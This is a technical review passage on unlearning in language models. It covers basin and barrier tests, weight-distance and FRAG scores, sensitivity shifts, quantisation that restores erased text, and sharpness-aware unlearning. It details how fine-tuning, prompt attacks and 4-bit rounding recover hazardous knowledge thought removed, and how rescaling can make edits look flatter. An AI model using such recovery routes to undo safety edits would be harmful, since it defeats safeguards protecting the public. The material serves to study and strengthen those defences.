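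The test depends only on how the articles rank, so a small shift in the probabilities of all the forgotten articles could move the score from one extreme to the other. The swing shows that models with similar recall can differ in privacy, but it may exaggerate the difference.

Resistance to relearning also varied among connected models. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two NPO models and three models on the curve between them, then fine-tuned the result on Wikipedia articles. The averaged model regained much less of its cybersecurity knowledge than a standard NPO model did. They also report that averaging improved the forgetting itself, cutting accuracy on the test questions from 24.1% to 21.5%. That difference means little, because guessing would score 25%.

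In a second case, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025, *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B-beta using a random 5% of WMDP's biology forget set. With enough passes over this sample, accuracy on the biology questions fell to 28.0%, compared with 30.5% after unlearning with the full set. General knowledge was almost the same in both cases. The forgetting score stayed nearly constant on the straight line between models unlearned with 5% or 10% of the data and models unlearned with all of it, and the researchers conclude that the models share a basin. They plotted only forgetting, so retained performance could have dipped along that line.

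Pal and colleagues then fine-tuned NPO models on up to 600 school maths problems or news items. In some settings, most clearly biology unlearning followed by maths problems, the models unlearned with small samples recovered faster and further than the model unlearned with the full set. A prompt attack on the RMU models undid about 20 points of forgetting, whichever sample they had been unlearned with.

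These two results give a fairly direct answer to whether resistance can vary within one basin. If connected models relearn at different speeds, an auditor cannot judge how well an edit will last from the fact that the edited model shares a basin with another model.

Pal and colleagues also found a likely reason why so little data is enough. They extracted the keywords from their samples and ran RMU on those words alone. This produced most of the forgetting, which suggests that the edit depends largely on vocabulary.

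### Recall falls before knowledge does

Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight line from the original model to an edited one. Little changed along much of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain stretches. On MUSE, word-for-word recall fell before factual recall. On TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell before the model began to pass the statistical comparison with the reference model. Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first suppresses knowledge and later removes it.

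The scores could produce this order without such stages. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.99 to 0.95. The chance of reproducing a 50-token passage drops from 61% to 8%, while the chance of giving a three-token answer drops only from 97% to 86%. TOFU's comparison yields a p-value, which can stay near zero until the two models' outputs are similar. It would therefore tend to change late. The points on the line are also mixtures of two sets of weights, and training may not have passed through them.

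### Connection to a retrained model

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between the edited models and a retrained one. Of the methods they tried on TOFU, only NPO gave forgetting scores that changed smoothly along the path. They infer that NPO works by a mechanism similar to retraining and that the other methods do not.

The inference about NPO relies on the converse of Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, and that converse has simple counterexamples. Cheng and Amiri's comparison between methods shows how it can mislead. On MUSE, the forgetting scores changed smoothly along the lines from gradient ascent to every other method, and Cheng and Amiri read this as a shared way of handling the forget set. But gradient ascent without a retain term wrecks the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it scored zero on MUSE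 for word-for-word recall, factual recall and retained knowledge. Mixing the weights of a model that can't answer anything with those of one that has forgotten the articles is unlikely to bring the articles back, whatever mechanisms the two use.

The conjecture concerns a rise in loss between two models that both do well on the same data. For the methods without a smooth line, the irregularities were in forgetting scores. Performance on other material stayed fairly stable for most methods, so the conjecture does not clearly support the claim of different mechanisms.

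### Why true removal may leave no barrier

The basin hypothesis predicts a barrier between the original and the reference model. There is little reason to expect one on TOFU, because both models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between image classifiers related in this way. Siddiqui and colleagues did find a barrier in their image experiments, where the original and reference models shared only their random starting weights.

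*Distance Is Not Enough*, by Chen and colleagues, reports the measurements needed to check most of this. They score recall by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. Their strongest attack fine-tunes the model for one epoch on the retain and forget sets together. The table gives results for a Llama model with about a billion weights that was meant to forget 20 of the 200 authors.

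| Model | Distance from original | Extraction before attack | Extraction after attack | Utility before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 3.3 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.593 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.512 | 0.442 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.096 | 0.396 | 0.402 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.056 | 0.701 | 0.577 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.275 | 0.499 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111.3 | 0.062 | 0.121 | 0.408 |

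The reference model hardly changed under the attack, even though the attack data included the forgotten authors. Most of what the edited models regained must therefore be knowledge they had kept.

The reference models are also close to the originals, at distances of 2.8 to 5.3 across two model sizes and three forget sets. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU moved the weights by 0.3 to 3.1, while the two pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, moved them by more than 110. A pruned model that still recovers some of the facts can therefore be over thirty times as far from the original as a model that never learned them.

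Chen and colleagues measured the barrier on the straight line between the original model and each edited model. The barrier was zero for 42 models edited with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or forget-retain pruning, although these methods differ greatly in how much they recover. Only selective pruning produced barriers, of 0.08 to 0.39, and in the table it recovered more than forget-retain pruning, which had no barrier. The label B_f suggests that they measured the barrier on the forget set. The basin hypothesis is about the retain set, so these results test it only imperfectly.

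Chen and colleagues do not report the barrier between the original and the reference model, which would be the most useful measurement. The shared parent and the short distance both suggest it would be zero. Cheng and Amiri's finding that utility stays fairly stable between most edited models and the retrained one is consistent with this. If there is no barrier, the path test cannot distinguish deep edits from shallow ones on TOFU.

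When a model learned the material in pretraining, as with hazardous biology, the reference model needs its own pretraining run. A loss barrier could then arise only because two long runs diverged. Whether true removal comes with a barrier would therefore depend on when the model learned the material.

### Which weights moved

Weight distance treats every weight alike, and Chen and colleagues show that this can make it badly misleading. They added random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until its distance from the original was 404. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and was 53.5% after fine-tuning on retain data. The model had unlearned almost nothing, yet someone judging by distance and lack of recovery would call this a very robust edit.

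Their alternative asks whether an edit falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Let W_ij be the weight that connects input j of a layer to output i. Run the original model on samples of both sets, and let a_j be the typical size of input j on the forget set and b_j its typical size on the retain set. Then define

F_ij = |W_ij| a_j / b_j and R_ij = |W_ij| b_j / a_j.

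F is large for weights that matter mainly to the forget set, and R for weights that matter mainly to the retain set. If D is the table of squared weight changes, the alignment score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. Chen and colleagues call the score the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG.

Suppose two weights both have size 1. The input to the first is four times larger on the forget set than on the retain set, and the reverse is true for the second. An edit that changes only the first weight scores about 0.94. Changing both equally scores zero, because the edit then has the same cosine with F as with R. Random noise therefore gets a low score however far it moves the model.

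The score should predict resistance because of how fine-tuning works. A layer computes y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, so the gradient for W_ij is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) x_j.

If input j is zero on all the attacker's text, this gradient is zero, so the weight does not move and an edit to it survives. This protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forget set, because that text makes those inputs active again. The protection also depends on the optimiser. Adam and similar optimisers divide each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a weight with a small but steady input can move almost as fast as any other.

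Chen and colleagues tested the alignment score on 30 models, covering five methods, three forget sets and two model sizes. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the alignment score and −0.36 for distance, where −1 means that a higher value always goes with less recovery. Without forget-retain pruning, which they designed on the same principle as the score, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

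The paper's detailed results do not reproduce the −0.74 correlation, though they list the distance, alignment score and recovery for each of the 24 models behind it. In those results, the rank correlation between distance and recovery is −0.10, as published, but the one between alignment score and recovery is only about −0.30. Rounding left many of the listed scores tied, but no way of breaking the ties makes the correlation stronger than −0.4. The listed scores may come from a different version of the calculation. Until someone resolves the difference, the alignment score's advantage over distance is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

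Even the −0.30 depends on selective pruning, which scores far above the other methods. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU are dense methods, which spread small changes over many weights. Among the 18 models edited with them, the listed scores are almost unrelated to recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks dense methods only coarsely. This is a serious limit, because dense methods are among the most widely used and their recoveries ranged from 0.07 to 0.78.

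Comparing the two pruning methods at nearly equal distance gives better evidence that location matters. Selective pruning removes whole neurons that are more active on the forget set, while forget-retain pruning picks individual weights. At a distance of about 120, extraction strength rose by 0.144 after selective pruning and by 0.049 after forget-retain pruning. The forget-retain model had lower utility (0.366 against 0.499), so damage might explain part of the gap. But when Chen and colleagues compared forget-retain pruning with RMU at similar utility, the pruned model still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less.

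However, forget-retain pruning cut the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's general knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8% and still left its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at 42.9%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The edit is also not deep by the reference model's standard. After ten epochs of the attack on the smaller Llama model, extraction strength reached 0.752 in the pruned model, compared with 0.365 in the reference model.

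### Resistance or collapse

A low recovery figure can mean that the edit worked, that it did nothing, or that it broke the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) try to separate these cases by measuring where an edit changed the model's sensitivity to its weights.

For a given body of text, they compute the gradient of the loss on each sample and average its square for every weight. This gives a list F̂ with one sensitivity for each weight. The shift caused by an edit from θ to θ′ is

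‖F̂(θ) − F̂(θ′)‖ / ‖F̂(θ)‖ × 100%.

They calculate it on the forget set, on material the model should keep from the same field, and on general Wikipedia text. A well-targeted edit should produce a large shift on the forget set and small shifts on the other two.

They then used fine-tuning to attack eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version regained on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

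| Methods | Shift on forget set | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | at most 0.08% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The models in the top row had nothing to regain because they had hardly unlearned anything. Those in the bottom row regained almost nothing because they had collapsed, as the large shift on general text shows. A test of general ability would also show the collapse, since these models lost much of their accuracy on unrelated questions. The shift is a useful cross-check on apparent resistance, but for detecting collapse it may add little to an ordinary benchmark.

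None of the eleven models combined real forgetting with strong resistance, so the experiment cannot show what a deep edit looks like on these measures. Models with larger shifts on the forget set tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65), so a large shift does not prove removal. The correlation is partly because the models in the top row had tiny shifts and nothing to recover.

On TOFU, most edits produced shifts close to zero. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that this is ambiguous, because removing a few facts added by fine-tuning may take very little change. The short distance between TOFU's original and reference models supports their point. On this benchmark, a small change in the weights or in sensitivity could come from a successful edit or a failed one.

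### Recovery by rounding the weights

Some edits can be reversed without any fine-tuning. Developers often shrink a language model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Zhang and colleagues found that this can restore unlearned text. Across the MUSE edits that included a retain term, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%.

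The table gives word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retain-set outputs | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

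Rounding uses none of the forgotten text and barely changed the reference model's recall, so the recovery is clean evidence that the edited weights still held the text. The model edited with gradient ascent alone appears to resist recovery only because it had also lost its other knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the size of the rounding steps. With N bits, the step is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

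where max|w| is the largest weight in a block. If that is 200, the 4-bit step is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. An edit that moves a weight from 3 to 8 then disappears, because both values round to zero. With 8 bits the step is about 1.6, so 3 and 8 round to different values and the edit survives. Unlearning methods use small learning rates to protect the model's other abilities, so most of their changes are far smaller than a 4-bit step.

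Zhang and colleagues say that a change must exceed the step to survive rounding, but this is too strict, because a weight near a boundary can cross it with a tiny change. *QUAIL* (2026) says more carefully that if a change is under half a step, there is a significant probability that the old and new weights round to the same value. If weights were spread evenly between boundaries, a change of one-hundredth of a step would alter about 1% of the rounded weights, each by a full step. The average change would then be the same as before rounding, but concentrated in far fewer weights. So erased changes may not be the whole explanation, and the disruption caused by rounding could matter too.

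Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, emphasise that disruption. They treat rounding as a small change to the weights and argue that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the edited model, while performance on the retain set is much less sensitive to such changes. On MUSE's news articles, they report that average retention of the knowledge meant to be forgotten rises from about 13% to 54% at 4 bits. Many of their baseline scores are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so their paper offers a new explanation more than an independent replication.

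Edits can survive rounding if each changed weight moves far enough. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For the NPO edit in the table, word-for-word recall at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to zero. The same approach applied to gradient ascent with retain-set training cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates the edit in a few layers and measures the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes. That share is more relevant here than total distance, since a long distance can consist of billions of changes that are each too small to survive.

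*KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting mostly survives 4-bit rounding on MUSE and WMDP, with some loss of general ability. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confines the edit to adapters, which are small matrices added to the network, and finds the result less sensitive to rounding than full fine-tuning. How a developer applies the rounding also matters. In *DurableUn* (2026), simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters brought back forgotten TOFU answers, but models with the adapters merged into the main weights behaved differently.

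Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of their image classifiers and recovered nothing. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed level as they reduced the number of bits, until the networks collapsed at around 8 bits. They suggest that language models are vulnerable to rounding because they have so many more weights, so each one changes very little. The arithmetic supports this, since a total distance of 1 spread evenly over 11 million weights changes each one by 0.0003, while the same distance spread over a billion weights changes each one by only 0.00003.

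Another, simpler explanation is that the rounding was not coarse enough. Rounding to 8 bits restored almost nothing in Zhang and colleagues' language models either, and the image networks stopped working before the rounding became any coarser. Surviving the rounding did not show that an edit was deep. The image models edited with SCRUB and circuit breaking kept their forgetting until they collapsed, yet fine-tuning on retained pictures reversed that forgetting almost completely.

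## Sharpness around an unlearned model

Rounding a model's weights changes each one slightly, and this can undo an edit. If such a small change restores the old behaviour, the forgetting objective F must rise steeply near the edited weights. Measuring this sharpness might therefore reveal a masked capability without a relearning attack.

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) state this hypothesis explicitly in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*. They studied models that describe pictures and had been trained, through unlearning, to stop mentioning objects that aren't there. They argue that ordinary unlearning leaves such a model in a sharp minimum, where the habit is suppressed but not erased. But their evidence of sharpness is that the invented objects return after brief fine-tuning, which is what sharpness is supposed to explain.

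### Three losses with different shapes

Calling an edited model sharp means little without specifying which loss is sharp. Small weight changes damage the model's general abilities if the retain loss R is sharp, and undo the forgetting if the forget loss F is sharp. An attacker who fine-tunes on the forgotten data lowers a third loss, L, which is the ordinary loss on that data.

For gradient ascent, F is simply −L, so the two are equally steep. For negative preference optimisation (NPO) they can differ greatly. On a single answer, NPO's objective is

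F = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the edited model gives to the whole answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a constant, often 0.1. With L = −log p, the slope of F is the slope of L multiplied by a factor of size

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

The factor is 1 before unlearning starts. Suppose the edit lowers the log-probability of a 25-token answer by 50, or 2 per token. The factor falls to about 0.013, and F becomes 75 times flatter than the loss the attacker would minimize. That flatness comes from the formula, so it would appear whether or not the knowledge was still in the weights.

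Measuring the slope of L instead has a different problem, because L is steep at the output for any model that gives the correct token a low probability, including a reference model that never saw the forget set. If a model gives the correct token probability p, the slope of −log p with respect to that token's score is p − 1, which is close to 0 when p is near 1 and close to −1 when p is near 0. A deep edit therefore need not make L flat, and it is more useful to compare the edited model's slope with the reference model's.

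### From a relearning attack to a gradient penalty

Fan and colleagues adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to help models generalise. They treat relearning as an opponent who may change the weights by any δ of length at most ρ, and train the model to keep its forgetting under the worst such change:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λR(θ) ].

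The opponent acts only on F. The retain loss keeps its ordinary form, with λ setting its weight.

Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so the method approximates F by a straight line. If g is the gradient of F at θ, then

F(θ + δ) ≈ F(θ) + g·δ.

For a fixed length, g·δ is largest when δ points along g. The worst change is therefore

δ* = ρg/‖g‖,

and it raises F by about ρ‖g‖. For example, if g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.01, the worst change is (0.006, 0.008) and F rises by about 0.05. Substituting δ* into the original problem gives

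min over θ of [ F(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + λR(θ) ].

Training on this objective requires the gradient of ‖g‖, which is Hg/‖g‖. Here H is the Hessian, the table of F's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The forgetting part of the update is then

g + ρHg/‖g‖.

H is too large to store for a model with billions of weights. SAM avoids storing it by computing an ordinary gradient at the shifted weights θ + δ*. To first order, this gradient equals the same expression, g + Hδ*. Each update therefore needs two gradient calculations on the forget set.

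The penalty measures slope, although its gradient depends on H. At a minimum of F, the slope is zero, so the penalty vanishes however strongly the surface curves. Unlearning usually stops elsewhere because it balances two losses. Where F + λR is lowest, g equals −λ times the gradient of R. A small ‖g‖ may therefore simply mean that little conflict remains between forgetting and retention.

The direction matters as much as the radius. In a model with d weights, the slope of F along a random direction is typically about ‖g‖/√d, which for seven billion weights is about 84,000 times smaller than the slope along g. A landscape plotted along two random directions can therefore look flat even when it is steep in the direction that matters for relearning.

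### What smoothing did to relearning

Fan and colleagues combined NPO with SAM, using ρ = 0.01, and also tried four other ways to smooth F. Randomised smoothing averages F over random weight changes. A gradient penalty adds ‖g‖ to the objective directly. Curvature regularisation penalises changes in the gradient between nearby points, and weight averaging combines the weights from different stages of unlearning.

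They then fine-tuned the edited models on 20, 40 or 60 forget-set samples from WMDP, and ran similar attacks on MUSE. SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently made relearning less effective, so the benefit is probably not specific to SAM. Smoothing also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, although the derivation does not guarantee this.

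Fang and colleagues applied the same derivation to two models that describe pictures, without perturbing the losses that protect other abilities. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the edit's improvement that relearning on 140 samples undid.

| Model and edit | Original | After edit | After relearning | Improvement undone |
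|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary unlearning | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 93% |
| LLaVA, smoothed unlearning | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 1% |
| mPLUG-Owl, ordinary unlearning | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 | 60% |
| mPLUG-Owl, smoothed unlearning | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 26% |

The contrast is large, but the smoothed edits also suppressed more invented objects to begin with, so the models differed in more than smoothness. The protection was also weaker against fine-tuning with adapters, which raised the smoothed LLaVA model's rate to 37.9%, a bigger increase than relearning on 140 samples produced.

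### Sharpening the forget set on purpose

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, made a seemingly opposite recommendation for image classifiers. They started from NegGrad, a version of gradient difference for such models. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, SAM still limits how much noise the network memorises from retained images but loses this advantage on forgotten ones.

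In unlearning experiments, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) preserved more of the model's ability but often led to less forgetting. On the most heavily memorised CIFAR-100 images, NegGrad with ordinary training left accuracy at 12.9% on the forget set and 68.2% on test images. With SAM, accuracy was 19.0% on the forget set and 72.8% on test images.

Tang and Khanna therefore designed Sharp MinMax, which divides the weights into two groups by the size of their gradients on the forget set. It trains one group on the retain set with SAM and uses the other to unlearn the forget set while maximising sharpness there, so that the forgetting fits those pictures closely and does not spread to similar ones. In the same setting, the method cut forget accuracy to 7.1% and kept test accuracy at 71.6%.

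The two methods push in opposite directions. For a gradient-ascent objective, F and L have gradients of equal length, so to first order the method of Fan and colleagues reduces the same quantity that Sharp MinMax increases. But Sharp MinMax sharpens only part of the network, and it is designed to make the model forget specific examples without harming accuracy. A precise edit could do that and still not survive an attack.

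If sharpness on the forget set made edits easy to reverse, Sharp MinMax models would relearn faster than NegGrad models. Tang and Khanna retrained their CIFAR-100 models on the whole forget set for one epoch. The table shows how many percentage points forget accuracy rose at each of two learning rates. ASAM is a version of SAM that scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size.

| Unlearning method | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.004 |
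|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| NegGrad with ASAM | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Sharp MinMax without ASAM | 13.1 | 16.1 |
| Sharp MinMax with ASAM | 8.3 | 12.7 |

With ASAM, Sharp MinMax relearned no faster than NegGrad. This is only weak evidence against a simple rule that sharp edits are shallow, because the experiment never varies the sharpening by itself. The result also averages over three forget sets, and on one of them accuracy was still about 97% after unlearning, so relearning could barely raise it. The experiment doesn't support a strong claim for smoothing either, since ASAM made almost no difference to NegGrad.

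Tang and Khanna also plotted the loss around their models and scored its flatness by the basin ratio, the share of nearby points whose loss is within half a standard deviation of the loss at the centre. Models unlearned with SAM were generally flatter. But some models trained without SAM also became flatter after NegGrad unlearning, which the researchers did not expect, so an auditor can't assume that unlearning sharpens the loss around a model. The basin ratio may also hide steepness, because if the standard deviation comes from the same plotted points, multiplying every loss difference by ten would leave the ratio unchanged.

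### SAUL and the price of flatness

*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026), the latest of these methods, applies sharpness-aware training to both the retain and forget losses. It minimises the retain loss while keeping L, the loss on the forget set, above a threshold α. The retain loss must stay low under the worst nearby weight change, and L must stay high even under the nearby change that most restores what the model forgot.

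A multiplier m controls the pressure to forget. After each step its new value is

max{0, m + μ(α − L)},

where μ is a positive constant and L is measured at that most recoverable point. While L is below α, m grows and the pressure increases. Once L exceeds α, m shrinks, and when it reaches zero the method trains only on the retain set.

Choi and colleagues caution that this robustness covers only weight perturbations and does not by itself imply resistance to prompt attacks or recovery attacks. Their main experiments compare forgetting and utility but don't include a relearning test, so SAUL shows that a developer can train for flatness with reasonable tradeoffs, but not whether the resulting edit lasts.

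The effect of smoothing F on utility depended on the rest of the method. Choi and colleagues tested this on TOFU with 1% of the data to forget. Without the threshold, smoothing F lowered a combined utility score from 61.2 to 57.3. With the threshold, the score rose from 66.0 to 72.8 when smoothing was added, although those two runs also used different values of α. Forgetting was nearly complete in all four cases.

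On WMDP, general knowledge fell from 58.1% to 54.2% with SAUL and to 41.4% with Fan and colleagues' method, at about the same level of forgetting. Choi and colleagues suggest that aggressive smoothing of F may explain the larger loss. However, they ran that method with a radius of 0.000005, one two-thousandth of the value Fan and colleagues used. At their learning rate of 0.0000125, a typical optimiser step could move a single weight further than the whole radius. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much general knowledge a model loses when unlearning flattens a wide region around it.

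*Unlearning-Aware Minimization* instead shifts the weights to where the forget loss is higher, then uses the gradients there to lower the retain loss. The term "sharpness-aware unlearning" therefore covers several different methods, and only those that keep the forgetting stable near the edited weights address relearning directly.

### How far relearning travels

Relearning is likely to travel well beyond the radius of 0.01 that the derivation protects. The first step of the Adam optimiser changes each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, updating 100 million weights moves the model about

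0.00001 × √100,000,000 = 0.1,

ten times the radius. Updating all seven billion weights of a model like Zephyr would move it about 0.84.

The edits are also larger than the 0.01 radius. In Chen and colleagues' TOFU experiments, gradient difference, NPO and RMU moved the weights by at least 0.3. Those were different models, so the comparison is rough, but the original model would lie far outside a ball of radius 0.01 around such an edited model.

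Smoothing could still slow the attack. Suppose F = −L, g is the gradient of F, and the attacker uses plain gradient descent with step size η. The first step raises F by about η‖g‖², so halving the gradient cuts the rise to a quarter. With Adam, the rise is about η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so halving the gradient only halves the rise. Smaller early gains could determine whether an attack of a few dozen steps succeeds, but they matter much less in a long one. Flatness may also extend beyond the radius used in training, or smoothing may lead training to a different kind of edit.

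*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may move the weights so far that higher-order terms dominate and the straight-line approximation fails. SAM can also reduce average curvature without reducing it in the direction that fine-tuning takes. Both cautions apply to a safety edit, because its survival depends on the path the weights take when an attacker fine-tunes the model on their own data.

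### Flatness as a target and as a diagnostic

Fan and colleagues' experiments show that training for flatness can make relearning harder. To use flatness as a diagnostic, an auditor needs evidence that, among edited models not trained to be flat, the flatter ones recover less of what they unlearned. The training experiments cannot provide this evidence, because training for flatness also changes how much a model forgets, how far its weights move and how much ability it loses.

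Methods other than smoothing can also slow recovery. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes an edit confined to parts of the network that causally support the unwanted capability. When models started from about 40% accuracy on WMDP, the edited model generally relearned more slowly than the alternatives that recovered most strongly, though longer training still restored much of the knowledge. Matching starting accuracy is also a good control for sharpness studies, because an edit that removed nothing can look stable too.

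A convincing test would measure the worst-case rise in a stated loss for many edited models and a reference model, attack them all, and check whether the measured rise predicted recovery. None of the sharpness-aware unlearning experiments above does this. The nearest evidence comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones, much as a safety edit can wear off under fine-tuning.

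The evidence that sharpness predicts forgetting is mixed. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found a clear correlation between the two, even across networks of different sizes. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) used a more specific measure, ‖Hg‖, where H is the curvature of the old task's loss and g is the gradient of the new task's loss. With frozen pretrained features, its rank correlations with forgetting were 0.79 and 0.75. In a convolutional network that forgot quickly, the correlation was only 0.19, even though curvature accounted for 77% of the damage. The paper suggests that the curvature may have changed quickly during training, so a measurement at the start no longer described it.

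Applied to unlearning, this measure would combine the curvature of F with the gradient of the attacker's data. It would not require a full attack, but the auditor would have to guess what data an attacker might use. Measuring overall sharpness avoids that guess but discards the direction. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* gives a related warning about overall sharpness. Even when it was held constant, the ease of unlearning still depended on how closely the curvature of different training examples aligned. That result is about how easily data can be forgotten, not directly about how easily it returns.

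*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that a score computed before an attack can predict recovery in unlearned language models. The score, J-Access, measures how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains, not sharpness. Across all the attacked models, its rank correlation with later recovery was 0.35, or 0.33 after controlling for visible forgetting and utility. Among models edited by the same method, the correlation was 0.45 for one version of the score and 0.71 for another. The score could not certify that any particular fact was gone.

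## Where curvature measures mislead

Two networks that give the same output for every input can have very different curvature. Sharpness depends partly on the scale of the weights, so a sharper edited model does not necessarily hold more hidden knowledge than a flatter one.

### The same function with fifty times the curvature

Take a network with two weights, a and b, that computes y = abx. If the correct output is y = x and x² averages 1 over the inputs, the mean squared error is

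L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Every pair of weights with ab = 1 solves the task, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature along each weight. At any of these solutions it equals

2b² + 2a².

This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both networks compute y = x.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) proves that ReLU networks can compute the same function but differ in curvature. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α, and dividing the weights out of it by α, leaves the output unchanged. If a minimum has any curvature, a suitable α can make that curvature as high as desired. In deep networks, rescaling can raise the curvature in many directions at once, so counting the sharp directions is also unreliable.

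Rescaling also changes the gradient's length, which sharpness-aware unlearning penalises. The pairs (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05) both give y = 0.5x, but the gradient's length is about 1.1 at the first and 10 at the second.

In this example, rescaling cannot bring the trace below 4. But many networks have normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights just before them. Multiplying those weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature along them by 100, so a developer could also make a model look flatter than it is.

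Ordinary unlearning changes the weights so little that accidental rescaling should rarely distort a comparison between an edited model and its original. The risk is greater when the edit uses weight decay or deliberately shrinks the weights, or when the reference model was trained from scratch.

### Adjusting sharpness for scale

Scale-adjusted sharpness, also called adaptive sharpness, lets each weight change in proportion to its own size. The worst-case version is

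max of L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is weight by weight. For small random changes of this kind, the average rise in loss is ρ²/2 times the sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ², where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i. In the two-weight network, that sum is 2b²a² + 2a²b², which is 4 at both solutions.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether this measure predicts how well a model does on data outside its training set. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the measure's correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, the flatter ones did worse on unusual kinds of images, such as sketches.

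They also examined 50 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, much like the models Juneja and colleagues grouped by the barriers between them. Error on the word-overlap part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04. Sharpness therefore gave almost no indication of which models used the shortcut, although barriers had given some in the earlier work.

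Higher learning rates generally produced flatter models. Unlearning methods often use different learning rates, so a difference in flatness between two edits may be due to the learning rate alone. Scale-adjusted sharpness still depends on the scale of the model's outputs. A classifier that already gets every training example right becomes flatter as its scores grow, though its answers stay the same. An edit that makes a model more or less confident could therefore change the model's sharpness without removing anything.

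The version of sharpness that best predicts generalisation also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a model that computes Σβᵢxᵢ, where each βᵢ is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The sum predicts generalisation well when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better when many do.

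These results concern generalisation, so they do not rule out a link between scale-adjusted sharpness and relearning. But they show that correcting for scale is not enough to make sharpness informative. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also calls scale invariance necessary but not sufficient. It proposes a measure based on how curvature is distributed across directions and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes another invariant measure that accounts for how much a weight change alters the model's predictions.

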